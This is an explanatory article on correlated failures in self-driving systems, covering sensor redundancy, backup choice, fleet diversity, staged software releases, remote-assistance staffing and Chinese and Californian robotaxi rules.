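Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, puts two perception systems in its driverless design, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Mobileye calls this True Redundancy and argues that the two systems fail independently, so their failure probabilities multiply. If each missed something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Mobileye could then test each system for tens of thousands of hours instead of the whole car for hundreds of millions.

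The argument works well where the sensors respond differently to the same conditions. Low sun can blind a camera, but lidar supplies its own light, and radar can detect a car through fog that hides it from a camera. But heavy rain, snow and spray from trucks degrade both cameras and lidar. Radar is less affected, but it gives a coarser picture, in which a stopped car can look like a metal plate or a bridge. The radar–lidar system therefore has to rely more on its coarser sensor when the camera system is also performing worse.

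Suppose bad weather makes up 1% of driving hours and accounts for half of each system's failures. Each system fails once in 10,000 hours on average, but once in 200 hours in bad weather. Both fail in the same hour about once in 4 million hours, 25 times as often as Mobileye's method of multiplying the average rates would give. They fail together this often even if their failures are independent in any given weather, just as separately written programs fail together on hard inputs.

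Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who set out the approach for Mobileye in 2017, allowed for some dependence, as long as joint failures were no more than a fixed multiple of the rate expected under independence. But somebody has to measure that multiple, and a test long enough to validate each system alone is far too short to measure their joint failures. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a joint failure show only that such failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours, which is no better than the rate claimed for a single system.

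The two systems also share the car's brakes and the software that predicts what other road users will do. A second set of sensors might not have corrected Waymo's wrong prediction about the towed pickup in Phoenix.

A second system can also add errors. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but stops unnecessarily more often. Two systems that each give a false alarm once every 500 hours would together give one about every 250 hours, and each unnecessary stop risks a rear-end collision. If the car brakes only when both systems report an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but a miss by either system can cause a crash.

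### When a less accurate backup helps

Suppose a car's main system fails on 1,000 of every million inputs, and the designer can choose among three backups.

| Backup | Failures of the backup, per million inputs | Correlation with the main system (ρ) | Joint failures, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy of the main system | 1,000 | 0.30 | 300 |
| Dissimilar system | 3,000 | 0.03 | 60 |
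| Dissimilar system that is weak in fog | 20,000 | 0.09 | 400 |

The dissimilar system in the second row fails three times as often overall as the near copy, but it fails on only 6% of the inputs on which the main system fails. Choosing it over the near copy cuts joint failures from 300 to 60.

The system that is weak in fog is also less correlated with the main system than the near copy is. But it fails often, including on 40% of the inputs where the main system fails, so choosing it over the near copy would raise joint failures from 300 to 400. A designer should therefore compare how often each backup fails when the main system has failed, because a backup with a low ρ can still fail in many of those cases.

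Any of the three is better than no backup, provided the car can detect which system is correct. The logic that does this can fail too, and it is usually more complicated for dissimilar systems than for copies. If the extra logic caused 250 failures per million inputs, the better dissimilar system would be slightly worse than the near copy. Switching between redundant units can be a weak point even in aircraft, as it probably was on the JetBlue A320.

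### Several operators in one city

A city could license two robotaxi companies with 500 cars each instead of one with 1,000. Suppose each company's whole fleet stops once in ten years, independently of the other's. The city would then have 500 stopped cars about once every five years, instead of 1,000 once every ten. The average number of stopped cars is the same. Two companies are better if traffic can still get around 500 stopped cars but not 1,000. If 500 are already enough to block ambulances, having two companies means ambulances are blocked about twice as often.

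A second company also keeps some cars running when regulators suspend the first, as Pony AI and WeRide did after the Wuhan stoppage. However, the two companies may use the same mobile network, and a blackout turns off traffic signals for both. Each also has a smaller pool of remote staff, which handles a surge less well than one large pool would. If the second company's cars crash more often, its passengers take a higher risk on every trip in return for protection against a rare event.

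### Training models to err differently

Developers can also try to make AI models fail on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all make the same mistake. One of their examples is a loan applicant who applies to several lenders and needs only one approval. They therefore measure the probability that every model wrongly rejects the same applicant.

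Such mistakes can come from the data or from random choices in training, such as a model's starting values. Training again on the same data may correct a mistake caused by unlucky random choices, but it won't correct one caused by a lack of necessary information in the data. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a particular group of creditworthy applicants, and the training set contains 10,000 people. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the set belongs to the group. Every model trained on that set might then reject the group's members, however many models there are. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

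They obtain a better result for "replicable" training methods. If such a method repeats the same random choices on a fresh sample of data, it nearly always gives the same answer about a given person. Its mistakes therefore depend mainly on the random choices, so new choices offer a real second chance. Let q be the probability that one model misjudges a particular person, and r the largest probability that a fresh sample changes the answer. If q is below one half, then for all but a fraction √r of possible training samples,

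Probability that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √r)^k

With q at 5% and r at 0.01%, three models would all be wrong at most 0.13% of the time on at least 99% of samples. Even if all three were always wrong on the remaining samples, they would all be wrong about 1.1% of the time overall, compared with 5% for three identical copies. But making r ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as much data, or more. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that training each model on its own sample is more practical, unless a developer needs replicability for another reason. Three such models, each wrong about the person 5% of the time, would all be wrong 0.0125% of the time and would need three times as much data as one model.

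If the developer can't get more data, training two models on half the data each makes both less accurate, but they can still have a lower joint error rate, on average, than one model trained on everything and used twice. The proof assumes that the method could in principle learn a perfect rule and that the training labels contain no errors, conditions that real loan records are unlikely to satisfy. Also, only people who can try both models benefit, while someone who deals with a single lender gets a less accurate model.

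### Who bears the cost of diversity?

Belgaid's October 2026 study of fertiliser advice has the same difficulty, because each farm uses only one model. He calculated how to divide farms among the three most accurate models without raising the average expected squared error by more than 10%. Total modelled loss was 11% to 42% lower, depending on the crop, than when every farm used the best model.

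Those figures assume a heavy weight on collective damage (λ = 20), far above every threshold Belgaid calculated for using a second model. They also assume that the models' shared errors are independent. When he set the correlation at 0.5, the gains shrank to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 they practically disappeared. The study is therefore better evidence of what the benefit depends on than of how large it is.

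The added error is spread unevenly across farms. For irrigated wheat, the plan leaves 92% of farms on the best model. Belgaid's threshold for that crop implies that the second-best model has more than twice the best model's expected squared error. Average error rises by only 10%, but about one farm in twelve gets much worse advice so that the region as a whole does better. Those farmers would reasonably want compensation, or at least a turn with the better model. Dividing the farms equally among the three models would raise average error by 23% to 99%.

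### Releasing software in stages

A company that can't make its cars differ much can still avoid updating all of them on the same day. Suppose it has 4,000 cars and sends a new release to 40 of them for three days, to 400 for the next four, to 1,600 for five more, and then to the whole fleet. It stops the release after three failures it can trace to the new software. The table gives average results for defects that cause failures at different rates, where a car-day is one car driving for one day.

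| How often the defect causes a failure | Third failure comes on | Cars with the new software by then |
|---|---|---|
| Once per car-day | day 1 | 40 |
| Once in 100 car-days | day 4 | 400 |
| Once in 1,000 car-days | day 8 | 1,600 |
| Once in 10,000 car-days | day 18 | 4,000 |

Staged release works best against a defect that appears immediately. If an update stopped cars from starting, staged release would limit the failure to 40 cars instead of 4,000. It does little against a rare defect, which reaches the whole fleet before anyone notices it. If every car immediately received the update containing the last defect in the table, the defect would be discovered sooner, on day 8, after the same three failures.

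Waymo's school-bus fault led to roughly one citation for every 13,000 car-days, which made it too rare for a schedule like this one to catch in time. A staged release also can't expose a defect that appears only during a blackout or on a particular date, unless the company simulates those conditions before the release.

Sending out a correction gradually leaves the old fault in some cars for longer. If Waymo updated its cars at an even pace over the 12 days of its school-bus correction, the average car waited six days. At the rate of the citations, that delay would lead to one or two more illegal passes in total. This is a modest harm to accept for a chance to catch a faulty correction, but the delay would not be justified if each failure were likely to kill someone.

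A company can avoid much of this trade-off by restricting where its cars drive while it tests the correction, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove onto a flooded road. The restriction reduces service, and passengers who switch to human-driven cars face a higher average risk of a crash.

Staged release doesn't protect cars from an outage in a cloud service they all use. Baidu, for example, could connect each tenth of its Wuhan fleet to a separate group of servers, so that losing one group would stop only that tenth. Separate groups cost more to run, and engineers have to keep the groups' settings consistent without copying one mistake into all of them.

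### Coping without the network or enough staff

A fallback that runs entirely on the car would let it reach a safe place even if it can't contact anyone. It needs computing power, up-to-date maps of places to stop, and testing, even though the car may not use it for years. It also means that a car already in difficulty has to drive further. Every car has the same fallback software, so a dormant fault could affect the whole fleet, much as Ariane 5's backup failed for the same reason as the active unit. Companies could look for such faults by cutting the connection to a few cars at a time on a test track.

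More remote staff would help when the network is working but more cars need help than the staff can handle. In the earlier blackout example, raising staff from 30 to 45 would cut stopped cars from about 200 to about 40, and nearly all of those 40 would be getting an answer at that moment. Keeping 15 extra seats filled around the clock takes at least 63 people working 40 hours a week, and they would have almost nothing to do on normal days. People on call would cost less, but they might arrive after the streets are blocked.

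Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car requested help every 40 minutes instead of every 20, the original 30 staff could keep the number of stopped cars at about 20. Waymo chose this approach after the San Francisco blackout, and can now mark blacked-out areas for its cars. Waymo also told California regulators that it has incident managers on duty at all hours, supported by more than 100 specialists on call, and that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking.

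Waymo's change makes a backlog less likely, but the cars make more decisions without a person checking them. The fleet therefore depends less on shared staff and more on shared software. If the software's rule for dark junctions is wrong for a particular junction, every car that passes through it may make the same mistake. The change is probably worthwhile, since the cars could usually handle dark junctions during the blackout, but Waymo has not published enough about those crossings for outsiders to judge.

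The order in which staff answer requests also matters when robotaxis block one another. Smith warns that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent. A system that tracks the whole group could clear it without extra staff, although it would be more complicated to build and test.

A city could also limit the number of robotaxis. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the California DMV had the company cut its fleet there by half, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night. A limit helps whatever causes the cars to stop, but fewer robotaxis also prevent fewer crashes. At Waymo's present rate, every 500 cars prevent about five crashes with serious injuries or deaths a year. A permanent limit is worthwhile only if the additional cars would cause more harm in mass stoppages, averaged over the years, than they would prevent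 in crashes. Temporary limits around fireworks or stadiums would apply where jams are most likely, and would give up much less of the safety benefit.

### What China requires

China's first mandatory safety standard for self-driving cars, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its June 2026 draft addressed the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan. According to 数智研究社, the draft required the car to respond sensibly using its own systems if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed. Internet Info Agency (2026) also reported that a level 4 car had to manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself. Under the draft, models that already had approval would have until August 2028 to comply.

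The government has since published the final text, which also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. In Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026), Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, says that a level 4 car performing its fallback should stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. Cars that stop in the middle of a ring road, as Baidu's did, would not meet that aim.

Manufacturers must also submit a safety file and pass third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. These tests can show whether a car pulls over when it loses its connection, but testing one car can't show whether a hundred cars on the same road would all find space to do so.

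Shanghai has gone further for driverless cars in testing and demonstration programmes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that its author compiled with help from language models and does not consider authoritative, summarises rules in force since 30 October. If a driverless car cannot move, the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes. Each car needs its own remote safety officer, although the city can let one officer cover up to three.

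Shanghai's ratio of one officer for every three cars would require 334 officers on duty for a fleet of 1,000. In March 2026, Waymo had one remote operator for every 43 cars, though its staff answer requests instead of supervising each car. Shanghai's ratio leaves much more capacity for a surge, but it eliminates much of the saving from removing the driver.

### What California requires

California adopted new rules for driverless fleets in April 2026, and the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. To comply during an event like the December blackout, when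 dispatchers waited on hold, a company would need enough people to answer all of these calls at once. The rule does not cover requests from the cars.

Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes or risk restrictions on its permit. This could keep new cars away from a fire before they block the street. It would help less with cars that are already stuck, and it wouldn't work for cars that have lost their connection. In a blackout, cars leaving the area may have to cross more dark junctions, so a late order could increase requests for help at the worst time.

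Remote assistants must meet training standards and hold a driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An earlier proposal would also have required a special permit, but the final rule requires one only for staff who drive cars remotely. These standards should improve individual answers, although a well-trained assistant can still face a long queue of requests.

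California will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). This gives companies a financial reason to retrieve cars quickly. But half an hour is a long time to delay an ambulance, and many cars that each cause a shorter delay could do more harm than one that exceeds the limit.

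Most of these requirements set a standard for each individual car, call or order. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for plans that cover a whole emergency, including lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the cars. They want local officials involved in the planning. Smith also argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco effectively subsidise driverless cars by dealing with stranded vehicles at public expense.

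None of the California or Chinese rules described here requires a company to measure how strongly its cars' errors are correlated. California's stoppage reports are the nearest thing to such a requirement, but they don't have to give the software version or the cause. China began drafting a mandatory standard in September 2026 for sending data on safety events to a national platform, according to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* guide. If that data includes the software version, cause and exact time of each failure, the regulator could calculate the correlation itself, even across companies.
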